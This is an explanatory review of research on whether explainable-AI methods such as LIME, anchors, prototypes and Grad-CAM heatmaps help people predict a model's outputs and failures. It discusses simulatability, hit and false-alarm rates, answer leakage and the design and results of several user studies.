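# Do explanations help people predict where an AI system will fail?

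## What does it mean to predict where an AI system will fail?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that tries to give people explanations, meaning information about why an AI system produced an output. A modern machine learning model turns an input, such as a scan or a sentence, into an output using thousands to billions of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers. Developers can measure how often a model errs on a set of test cases, but they can rarely tell from its numbers which case it will get wrong next. Explanations might help people predict this. Researchers have tested whether they do by asking people to make predictions about models, and the meaning of the results depends on exactly what people had to predict.

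### Why people want to foresee errors

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, promised early on that explanations would let users of opaque systems say "I know when you fail". The promise appeared in slides for prospective contractors, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), which listed "When do you fail?" among the questions these users have. Three years later, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, changed the wording to "I know when you'll fail". Its list of ways to measure an explanation had separate entries for predicting what the system will do and for assessing its strengths and weaknesses.

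Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that, for a complex task, nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail. If explanations let people inspect the system's reasoning, they can at least check whether it is sound in cases that nobody thought to test. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought some systems don't need explanations, such as postal-code sorters, whose mistakes do little harm, and aircraft collision avoidance systems, which engineers have studied and validated thoroughly.

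An error rate also doesn't show which inputs a model gets wrong. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that someone about to hand control to a model should care "for which examples it is right" as well as how often. If the model errs on the same inputs that people get wrong, handing over control doesn't make results worse on average. But keeping a person in charge may always help if the model errs on inputs that people would have judged correctly.

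The EU's AI Act requires providers to deliver high-risk systems in a form that lets human overseers understand the systems' capacities and limitations and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" (European Commission, *Article 14*, July 2026 text). For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a related argument about much more capable systems in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He argued that people cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour without understanding a model's internal mechanisms, and that better understanding could help them "set bounds on the range of possible errors". Amodei had in mind researchers examining a model's internals,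 not users reading a note beside each answer, but both approaches are meant to help people anticipate errors.

### From understanding to prediction

In 2016 researchers had no agreed meaning for "interpretable". Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that the field relied on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it". Their paper and Lipton's each offered a more precise definition, and both involve a person working out what a model will do.

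Lipton's standard is the stricter one. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Whether a model passes therefore depends more on its size than its type. A decision tree (a chain of yes/no questions ending in an answer) passes only if it is shallow, and a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, passes only if it has few enough of them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still applies the standard this way, limiting the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

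Doshi-Velez and Kim dropped the requirement that a person work through the model's calculations. Their test gives a person an input and an explanation and asks them to predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". The test works for any model, however large, and the score is the share of outputs the person predicts correctly. Researchers now use "simulatability" mostly in this looser sense, to mean how well a person, or another model standing in for a person, can predict a model's outputs.

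A correct prediction suggests that a person understands the system but doesn't prove it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that some participants predicted a simulated AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. This matters for predicting failures because a mistaken rule can match the model's decisions on ordinary inputs but not on unusual ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves classed the prediction test as a simplified task. They thought experts doing their real work would provide better evidence, with measures such as whether an explanation leads to "better identification of errors". They left open how much of the real task a simplified one has to preserve.

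### The kinds of explanation

Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, labels film reviews as positive or negative. It receives the review "The plot is thin and the jokes are old, yet I left grinning." The reviewer liked the film, but the model labels the review negative.

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Here "thin" might get −0.4, "old" −0.3 and "grinning" +0.2. LIME, a common method, computes the scores by making many altered copies of the review, recording the model's output on each and fitting a simple linear model to the results. SHAP averages how much the output changes when a word is added to different combinations of the other words. A heatmap shows the scores as colour, with the strongest shade on the words, pixels or stretches of a curve that mattered most.

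Anchors, another method, produces a rule, such as "if a review contains 'thin' and 'old', the output will almost certainly be 'negative', whatever the other words are". A prototype explanation points to a known case that the model treats as similar, perhaps an earlier review complaining of a thin story and stale jokes. A counterfactual example is an edited input that changes the output. For this review, replacing "thin" with "light" might be enough to change the output to "positive". *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared all four approaches on film reviews and census-style records.

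With a transparent model, the explanation is the model itself. It might be a short table of word scores that a reader adds up: −0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.5, which is below zero, so the model predicts "negative". These scores look like the feature attribution above, but they are the whole computation and stay the same for every review. LIME's scores approximate a more complicated computation for text similar to one review, and may be a poor guide to the next review.

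A language model can also write its own explanation, either as reasoning before the answer or as a justification after it. This is called a self-explanation, for instance "The reviewer criticises the plot and the humour, so the review is negative." Its fluency is not evidence that the plot and humour drove the output. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the output. Lipton warned that explanations made after the fact can be plausible but misleading, especially when developers tune them to satisfy the audience.

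An explanation can be high in faithfulness but low in simulatability, or the reverse. For example, a perfectly faithful explanation may be too long for anyone to use. What counts as a good explanation also depends on the prediction task.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Studies in this field give people one of four tasks. In the table, *x* is the input, *f(x)* is the model's output, and *y* is the correct answer.

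| Task | What the person sees | What the person has to say |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | A new input *x* | What *f(x)* will be |
| Counterfactual simulation | *x*, the output *f(x)* and an altered input *x′* | What *f(x′)* will be |
| Failure prediction | *x*, before any output | Whether *f(x)* will be wrong |
| Error detection | *x* and the output *f(x)* | Whether *f(x)* is wrong |

In the film review example, forward simulation means reading the review and predicting that the model will output "negative". In counterfactual simulation, the person already knows that the output was "negative" and has to predict what it would be if, say, the remark about the jokes were removed. Doshi-Velez and Kim first framed this task in reverse, asking people which change would produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal gave people the change and had them predict the result, which is easier to run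 at scale. Later work, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), describes the task in this form. Failure prediction would mean predicting, before seeing the output, that the model will get this review wrong. Error detection would mean recognizing that "negative" is a mistake after seeing it.

Success at one prediction task may not carry over to another. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) notes that forward simulation from feature attributions requires a person to multiply each input by its score and add up the results. In that work, people under time pressure did best at forward simulation with sparse explanations, which name only a few features. Robust explanations, which change little when the input changes a little, worked best for counterfactual simulation.

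Overseers, the people responsible for deciding when to trust, check or stop a system, also need different abilities for different tasks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, from error detection, in which a person judges the system's behaviour and decides whether to override it. To take over before the damage is done, a person must predict the failure. Someone who reviews finished outputs only needs to detect errors, provided there is time to review them all.

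### Predicting the output is not the same as predicting the failure

A model fails on an input when *f(x)* ≠ *y*. The expression has two sides, and forward simulation covers only the left one.

This hardly matters for the film review, because any reader can see that the reviewer enjoyed the film. Someone who knows that *y* is "positive" and predicts that *f(x)* will be "negative" has predicted a failure. Because there are only two possible labels, someone who knows *y* and predicts that the model will be wrong has also predicted its output.

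Suppose a clinician knows a tool that examines head scans for bleeding so well that they can predict which scans it will flag. If they cannot tell whether this patient is bleeding, they can predict *f(x)* but have nothing to compare it with. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants predicted whether a simulated AI would put an artificial curve in Class A or Class B. The researchers chose a task where outside knowledge could not help, and a participant could get every prediction right without any independent view of which class was correct. Overseers of a system that outperforms them will often be in a similar position, because they need the system to tell them *y*.

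People can also foresee a failure without knowing what the output will be. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, studied a model that answered questions about images by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. It was bad at detailed counting. Anyone who knows that can look at a photograph of a crowd, read the question "How many people are there?" and expect a wrong answer, without counting the crowd or knowing whether the answer will be 5 or 10. People with no experience of the model judged correctly whether it would be right or wrong 62.66% of the time, but named its exact answer only 21.27% of the time. The two tests used different images, and many of those in the exact-answer test were irrelevant to the question, so the difference between the tasks does not explain the whole gap.

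### Why one accuracy score is not enough

Suppose a model errs on 20 of 100 items, and two people try to predict which ones. Ana predicts a correct answer for every item. Ben flags 30 items as likely failures, and the model errs on 15 of them.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures flagged, out of 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Correct outputs flagged, out of 80 | 0 | 15 |
| Correct judgements, out of 100 | 80 | 15 + 65 = 80 |
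| Hit rate | 0% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | about 19% |

Both score 80%. The hit rate is the share of real failures that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the person flags by mistake. If *p* is the model's failure rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

accuracy = *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*).

With *p* = 0.2, accuracy is 80% whenever *F* is a quarter of *H*. A third person who caught all 20 failures but raised 20 false alarms would also score 80%.

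Ana misses 20 failures and raises no false alarms, while Ben misses 5 failures and raises 15 false alarms. Ben is therefore the better overseer whenever a missed failure is worse than a false alarm, which is usually the case when people choose to oversee a system.

A high hit rate proves little by itself, since a person can reach 100% by flagging everything. Predictive skill shows in the gap between the hit rate (*H*) and the false-alarm rate (*F*). Someone who flagged 30 items at random would on average catch 6 of the 20 failures and wrongly flag 24 of the 80 correct outputs, so both rates would be 30%. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to human oversight. In that theory, the gap is measured by sensitivity, *d′* = *z(H)* − *z(F)*, where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Random flagging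 gives a *d′* of 0, and Ben's is about 1.56. A separate measure, the criterion, describes how readily a person flags anything at all.

An explanation can raise the false-alarm rate while barely changing the hit rate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models act as overseers, accepting or rejecting another assistant's recommendations. When the overseers saw a more detailed account of the checks the assistant had supposedly made, the hit rate across the five rose only from 99.3% to 100%. In the most susceptible overseer, though, false alarms rose from 58% to 96%. Although these overseers were models, a study of people would miss the same kind of shift if it counted only the errors caught.

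In the image-question study, Ana's strategy of always guessing that the model would be right scored 58.29%. People without experience of the model scored 62.66%, only about four points higher. Given how often the model failed, that score fits equally well with people catching 90% of the failures at a false-alarm rate of 57% or catching 20% of them at a false-alarm rate of 7%.

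## How can an experiment isolate what an explanation adds?

People can score well on Doshi-Velez and Kim's prediction test without understanding the model. They may read the output off the explanation, or do well because they know the right answer to the task. If the rules let them skip items, they can also avoid the hard ones. An experiment has to rule out these possibilities before its results can show that the explanation helped people understand the model.

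### How a simple test misleads

An explanation describes an output, so it often reveals that output. Researchers call this answer leakage. Hase and Bansal pointed out that LIME displays the model's predicted probability along with its word scores. If the film review about the thin plot and old jokes came with "probability of positive: 0.3", a participant could predict "negative" without looking at the word scores. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which a heatmap encodes only the prediction. Participants would predict every output correctly without learning anything about how the classifier works.

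People can also predict many of a model's outputs from knowing the subject, without knowing the model. Hase and Bansal's film-review classifier labelled 81% of unseen reviews correctly. Someone who could always tell what the reviewer thought, and assumed the model would agree, would predict 81% of its outputs but miss every failure, as Ana did by predicting a correct answer for every item.

The effect of letting people skip items is easiest to see in an early user study. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced rule-based explanations called anchors and compared them with LIME. The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Part of the study used two sets of records, one about people's incomes and one about whether released prisoners were rearrested. For each set, the students looked at ten of the model's predictions without explanations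 and then predicted its output for ten new people. They made ten more predictions after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing two. Each student used anchors for one set of records and LIME for the other.

Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to answer only when they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". They scored accuracy only on the items students answered. The first two columns below give their average results for the income records. The other two are rough calculations from those averages, one counting every skipped item as wrong and the other giving it a 50% chance of being right.

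| Income records | Items answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all items | Correct, if skipped items were coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% | 54% |
| One LIME explanation | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% | 66% |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 43% | 72% |

Students with an anchor were right every time they answered, but they answered fewer than half of the items. Whether anchors come out best or worst depends on how the students would have answered the rest, which nobody asked them to do. For the rearrest records, anchors come last whether skipped items are counted as wrong or as coin tosses. Students with one anchor answered only a quarter of the items and were right on 97.8% of those. Their score on all items was 24% with skipped items counted as wrong, compared with 53% for students without any explanation, or 62% compared with 71% with skipped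 items counted as coin tosses.

Ribeiro and colleagues scored the test this way because, they argued, people can hardly claim to understand a model if they are often wrong when they think they know what it will do. An overseer who knows when not to predict can send the uncertain cases for checking. LIME sometimes made students more willing to predict but less accurate. On questions about one photograph, it raised the share of items they answered from 39.8% to 71.5%, while their accuracy on those items fell from 61.5% to 57.5%.

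Still, a score based only on answered items favours narrow rules. One anchor in the paper explains why the model predicted that a man earned more than $50,000. It has nine conditions, covering his country, capital losses, race, sex, age, education, occupation, marital status and role in the household. A participant could be right every time this rule applied and still be unable to predict the output for almost anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that such anchors generalize poorly and suggested that LIME might be preferable in these cases.

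### Hase and Bansal's four controls

Hase and Bansal's 2020 experiment has become a reference point for later work because it dealt with these problems together. It had four controls:

1. **Separate items.** In the forward test, participants saw explanations for one set of inputs and made predictions about another. Three earlier studies, including the image-question study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, had used the same items for both.
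2. **A baseline without explanations.** Participants first made their predictions after seeing the same examples unexplained. The simulatability gain is the change in their accuracy once they had the explanations.
3. **Balanced items.** The model was right on half of the test items and wrong on the other half, so that always guessing the true label would score 50%.
4. **Forced predictions.** Participants had to answer every item.

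The forward test had four rounds. Participants first studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's output. They then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had. In the third round, they studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and in the fourth they repeated their predictions for the same new inputs. They could not look back at the examples while predicting.

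In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true label, the model's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the output for the altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation was about the original input, so it did not state the answer. Half of the alterations changed the model's output, so always answering "no change" would score 50%.

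Balancing also helps in studying failures. If a participant knows the true labels and the model errs on half of the items, the earlier formula for accuracy becomes ½ + (*H* − *F*)/2, so accuracy rises only when the hit rate rises relative to the false-alarm rate. Ana and Ben, who both scored 80% when the model erred on a fifth of items, would score 50% and 78% on a balanced test. But participants see far more errors in a balanced test than in ordinary use, so their scores don't show how well they would do in ordinary use.

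Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, then trained and tested them in person. They excluded two who did badly on a screening test and one who finished extremely quickly. Ten people took part a second time with different data and a different kind of explanation. This gave 39 user tests and 2,166 responses, 1,103 from the forward test and 1,063 from the counterfactual test.

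The models were small neural networks. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In each user test, the participant worked with one type of data and one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, anchors, prototypes, counterfactual examples or a composite of all four. Hase and Bansal's counterfactual method, which they called "decision boundary", showed the edits step by step.

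The prototype method is itself a model, so it explained its own outputs rather than those of the network the other methods explained.

### What they found

The table gives participants' average accuracy without explanations, then the change in percentage points, with its 95% confidence interval, for each kind of explanation. Bold marks results with *p* below .05. The two data columns combine both tests, and the two test columns combine both types of data, so every response counts twice.

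| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
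| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

LIME improved predictions on the income records by 11.25 points (*p* = .014), and prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by 9.53 points (*p* = .032). Hase and Bansal could not distinguish any of the other 18 changes from zero.

That does not show that the other explanations had no effect, because the intervals stretch roughly 8 to 13 points on either side of each estimate. For film reviews, the result for LIME is compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11. With about four user tests for each pairing of data and explanation, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects.

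The *p*-values also make the two positive results look stronger than they are. Even if no explanation had any effect, one comparison in 20 would on average fall below .05. Two comparisons did here, and they are not independent evidence because they overlap. It seems fair to treat both gains as leads to follow up. Hase and Bansal suggested that prototypes might help only when people can see them next to the input, as they could in the counterfactual test but not in the forward one.

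Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether participants got the item right. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. For income records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. The composite explanation of income records received one of the highest average ratings, 5.1, but improved accuracy by only a third of a point. Hase and Bansal noted that they had not ruled out a link between ratings and accuracy. But if there is none, asking people to rate an explanation won't show whether it helps them predict the model.

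### Why an explanation of one input may not help with the next

One item from the counterfactual test shows how difficult the task could be. The model had labelled this review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." Participants had to predict its output for an altered version: "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." The model labelled it negative. With explanations, only 7 of 13 responses were correct, and no method did better than the baseline.

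The anchor for the original review was the single word "bittersweet". As long as the word is present, the output will almost certainly be positive. The altered review doesn't contain the word, so the anchor gives no information about its output. An anchor describes a condition that is enough for an output, and people predicting the effect of a change often need to know which conditions are necessary.

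LIME listed five words, including all three that the alteration replaced. Each had a weight smaller than 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91 that did not depend on any of the five. Anyone adding up the numbers would conclude that these words hardly mattered and that the output would stay positive, because LIME's list left out whatever the output depended on.

The decision boundary method showed a negative version of the review: "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events." But participants could not tell whether "teary" and "devoid" would have the same effect as "sappy" and "link". The prototype was a review of another film, with no words marked as important.

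Explanations did better when the alteration did not change the important words. The model had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME attributed this mostly to "funny" and "moment". The altered version kept both words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", which has a similar meaning, so participants could reasonably infer that the output would stay the same. Among people using LIME or prototypes, five of six responses were correct with the explanation, compared with three of six without it.

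Ribeiro and colleagues had already called the underlying problem "unclear coverage": a LIME explanation doesn't show which other inputs it applies to. In one of their examples, "not" pushes the output towards positive because the review contains "not bad". A reader who applies that score to a review containing "not good" will be misled. Anchors make their coverage explicit, but it can be small. For one model of the rearrest records, the average anchor applied to only 4.8% of people in the test set. In a computer simulation, ten anchors chosen to cover different kinds of people together applied to about half of the people. Hase and Bansal did not select examples this way because the technique works for only some of the explanation methods they tested, and they acknowledged that LIME and Anchors might have done better with it.

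### Weaknesses in the design

Hase and Bansal thought their forward test might have relied too much on memory. Participants studied 16 examples and then had to predict without looking back at them, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned. A poor result could therefore mean that the explanations were uninformative or that people forgot them.

The altered reviews were also unnatural. A program made them by swapping words for others that tend to appear in similar contexts, then picked versions that produced the output the researchers needed. The results included phrases such as "vibrant with devoid events". Hase and Bansal defended including them because a model will respond even to strange inputs, and they wanted to assess all of its possible behaviour. This is reasonable if the goal is to understand the model completely, but such reviews are a less convincing test of whether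 people can foresee the failures they are likely to encounter.

Colin and colleagues raised the more basic objection that participants always made their predictions without explanations first, then with them on the same items. By the second attempt, participants had also had more practice and were perhaps more tired. Hase and Bansal had written that any improvement in the final round could come only from the explanations, but their experiment had no group that repeated the test without ever seeing explanations, which would have shown how much practice and fatigue mattered. Colin and colleagues also objected to showing true labels during the learning rounds, since the task was to predict the model's output, whether or not it was right.

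### What later studies kept and dropped

Two experiments from the following year kept most of the controls and changed the parts that had caused trouble. Colin and colleagues tested 1,150 people online and assigned each to a single condition, so the order of conditions could not affect the results. They left explanations out of the test rounds but kept the studied examples on screen so that participants didn't have to remember them. In the two experiments where people could recognize the animals for themselves, half of the model's outputs were wrong. To check whether any heatmap would help by making people pay closer attention, they also added a placebo, a heatmap of whatever was visually striking in the image, computed without the model. People who saw the placebo scored between 0.94 and 1.02 times as well as those who saw no heatmap, so extra attention probably does not explain the gains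 that real heatmaps produced in two of the three experiments.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, chose a task where knowing the subject helped little. Their models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake and were right almost 90% of the time, while people manage only about 60%. The 173 participants took one test item after every two training items, so they had less time to forget what they had learned. A separate group saw no explanations. During training, participants could also edit a review and watch the model's output change.

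None of the explanations clearly improved people's predictions. For the more complex of the two models, people without explanations predicted 57.1% of outputs correctly, and people who had studied LIME explanations predicted 56.4%. But Arora and colleagues also asked participants to edit reviews to make the model less confident. Participants who had studied lists of words that a simpler copy of the model associated with each label reversed the output in 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for the group without explanations. Knowing a few words that influence a model can be enough to change its output but not to predict it.

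Written explanations make leakage harder to avoid, because they usually argue for a particular answer. For example, "The reviewer criticises the plot and the humour, so the review is negative" contains the output. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. They didn't regard such explanations as bad, so they adjusted the score instead of excluding them. An item counted as leaking if a language model, acting as the observer, correctly predicted the output from the explanation alone. They calculated the simulatability gain separately for leaking and non-leaking items, then averaged the two.

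Suppose an explanation method gains 20 points on 90 leaking items and nothing on 10 others. The ordinary average is 18 points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is 10. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that this adjustment can fail when leakage is very frequent. When 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the other 3%.

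Studies of language models' own explanations have used these controls less consistently. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) scored predictions only on altered questions that the explanation could settle, which again favors narrow explanations, although it measured their generality separately. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, noted that this earlier work had run the test only with explanations, and they added a baseline without them. They also required an answer to every item, but did not describe balancing the items by whether the model was right. Some of their altered questions were so similar to the originals that people could predict 82% of the answers without an explanation, which left little room for improvement.

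Some studies omit even the oldest control. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (November 2026), a study of a bird classifier, participants appear to have predicted the model's output from an explanation of that same output. Such a test can show that an explanation communicates the model's decision, but not that it helps people predict the next one.

Language models used in place of human participants can take similar shortcuts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) balanced its items so that always giving the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, LLM simulators scored above 70% after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the classes, so they must have matched at least 40% of the model's errors. A baseline is still necessary partly because balancing stops a simulator from scoring well just by being right, but not by making the same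 mistakes as the model.

Poché and colleagues also replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that simulators had to rely on the explanations. They then added an empty explanation that only named the predicted class. It beat every other method of its type because it revealed what the anonymous labels stood for. They recommend including such an explanation in future tests to show how much of a score comes from this leakage.

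An explanation can also pass all four of Hase and Bansal's controls but help mainly by giving information about the task rather than the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, an LLM simulator predicted how other language models would answer questions about a passage. Seeing the step-by-step reasoning of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, improved its predictions of Llama's answers to further questions by 24.0 points. The same reasoning improved its predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent model's answers, rather than from information about Llama. Researchers can check for this by giving participants an explanation from a different model and seeing how much of the gain remains.

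## Do heatmaps help people predict what a model will do?

In most tests, heatmaps have made little difference to how well people predict the outputs or failures of image models. They have helped most when a model relied on something people could see once they knew where to look, such as the snow behind a wolf. The image-question experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues is the most direct test, because participants had to predict whether the model would be wrong.

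### Predicting failures on questions about images

The 2016 model behaved in regular ways. When asked the colour of a small object, such as a soda can, it might name the dominant colour in the picture. It did much the same when asked "What color is the grass?" about a picture with no grass. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, noted that 49% of the time the model reached its answer after only half of the question. People could learn such patterns just by watching what the model did.

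Each of the 280 participants, all online workers, saw one of seven questions, such as "What time is it?", paired with 100 images, the first 50 for training and the rest for testing. Some predicted whether the model would be right, and others predicted its exact answer. During training, some participants learned after each prediction whether the model had been right or what it had answered.

Feedback raised the accuracy of failure predictions by 13.09 percentage points, from 62.66% to about 76%. Accuracy at naming the model's exact answer rose from 21.27% to 51.11%. Because each person saw only one question, some of the gain in failure prediction may have come from learning how often the model got that question wrong. But people also learned to tell images apart, since always giving the model's most common answer to each question would have scored 31.43% on the exact-answer task, well below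 their 51.11%. People learned that the model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and that it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than clock times.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested three kinds of explanation. The first was an attention map, which showed how much weight the model gave to each region of the image and each word of the question. The second was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, which didn't show what those answers were. The third was a heatmap made with Grad-CAM, the most common method in later studies.

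Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, each recording how strongly some visual pattern appears at each position. For each grid, Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for the chosen answer would change if each value rose slightly, and averages the results to get a weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. If *A*ₖ is a grid and *w*ₖ its weight, the heatmap is max(0, Σ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ), stretched to the size of the image. A grid may have only 14 by 14 cells, so the heatmap marks broad regions rather than fine details.

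None of the three explanations made a statistically significant difference to either task. People who had both feedback and an explanation did no better than people with feedback alone, even when they still had the explanation during the test. Explanations didn't help people without feedback either.

The study could have missed a small benefit from heatmaps, because it divided 280 people between two tasks and at least nine combinations of feedback and explanation, so each average comes from roughly 15 people. But feedback had a clear effect in groups of about that size, so an equally large effect from heatmaps would probably have shown up too.

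The heatmaps contained some information about failures. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict when the model would be wrong. A network given the question and a description of the image was right 65% of the time, and one given the Grad-CAM heatmap instead of the description was right 73.14% of the time. But these networks learned from a large set of examples, and a person with 50 examples may not find the same patterns. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations. The confidence bars were less informative. A simple cut-off on the model's confidence in its top answer predicted failures with 60% accuracy, barely above the 58.29% from always expecting the model to be right.

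### Two studies that found a benefit

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) repeated the failure prediction task with a 2017 model and found that explanations did help. The study divided 90 people into a control group and five groups that saw heatmaps or other explanations, such as boxes around objects and short descriptions. After each prediction, participants saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers.

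People given explanations predicted more accurately when the model was wrong (*p* < .0001). When it was right, the difference could have been due to chance (*p* = .061). An overseer would want this result, because the hit rate rose without a clear change in the false-alarm rate.

The evidence is weaker than the *p*-value suggests. Some explanations used human-written image labels, which gave participants information that did not come from the model. Participants also completed as many trials as they could in an hour. The 15 people in the control group completed 4,124, while the 15 who saw every kind of explanation completed 846. The control group presumably spent much less time on each image, and the study had no placebo heatmap to show how much of the gain came from looking longer. The statistical test also treated every prediction as independent, although more than 10,000 predictions came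 from only 90 people. When the model was wrong, people who rated the explanations as more helpful predicted less accurately.

*Multimodal Explanations* (2018) also found that explanations helped people guess whether a model had answered correctly. The model was right on half of the items. Participants saw the correct answer and a heatmap and sentence justifying the model's answer, but not the model's answer itself. The explanations likely leaked that answer. If the correct answer is "tennis" and the sentence is about a baseball bat, a participant can tell that the model was wrong without knowing anything about how it works.

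### Predicting an image classifier's mistakes

A heatmap can't reveal a network's output for an image if people only see heatmaps of other images. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues used this design in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), with 64 people who had a technical background. Participants predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar ones. The network had labelled six of these correctly, missed the animal in three and detected an animal that wasn't there in the other three.

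Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of these examples. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network until every pixel has a share of it. People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them (*p* = .045), a gain of less than one more correct prediction per 14 photographs.

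The network was wrong on eight of the 14 photographs, but participants expected it to be right 67.3% of the time. They predicted the outcome correctly for 79.4% of the photographs it got right, 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of the animals it missed. Participants could partly tell failures from successes, since they predicted an error for about 42% of the photographs the network got wrong and about 21% of those it got right. Their main problem was expecting too few failures. Alqaraawi and colleagues described the predictions of errors as worse than chance, which is true only of the raw percentages. These figures combine people with and without heatmaps, so they don't show whether the heatmaps helped anyone predict a failure.

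The heatmaps changed what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Things a heatmap could highlight, such as ears, legs or an animal's outline, made up 83.9% of the features listed by people with heatmaps, compared with 54.6% for people without them. For horses, people with heatmaps also mentioned colour and background less often. This focus could be a disadvantage when a failure has another cause, such as poor contrast or dim light, which a heatmap can't highlight because it is a property of the whole picture. When the network misses a cat, the heatmap for "cat" may be almost blank, since the network detected little evidence of one.

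In another study from the same year, heatmaps made predictions worse. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed online workers photographs that a classifier had mislabelled. Workers knew the correct label and had to pick from five options the wrong label the classifier had given. Some also saw five heatmaps of the photograph, made by three methods including Grad-CAM. In a first experiment, accuracy was 81% without heatmaps and 73% with them. Many workers had taken part in both conditions, so Shen and Huang ran a second experiment with separate groups and 200 new photographs. The table shows the second experiment's results by the likely cause of the error.

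| Likely cause of the error | Photographs | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| It labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The two classes look alike | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| It relied on the setting, such as a bathroom | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The "correct" label was itself wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |
| All photographs | 200 | 73% | 63% |

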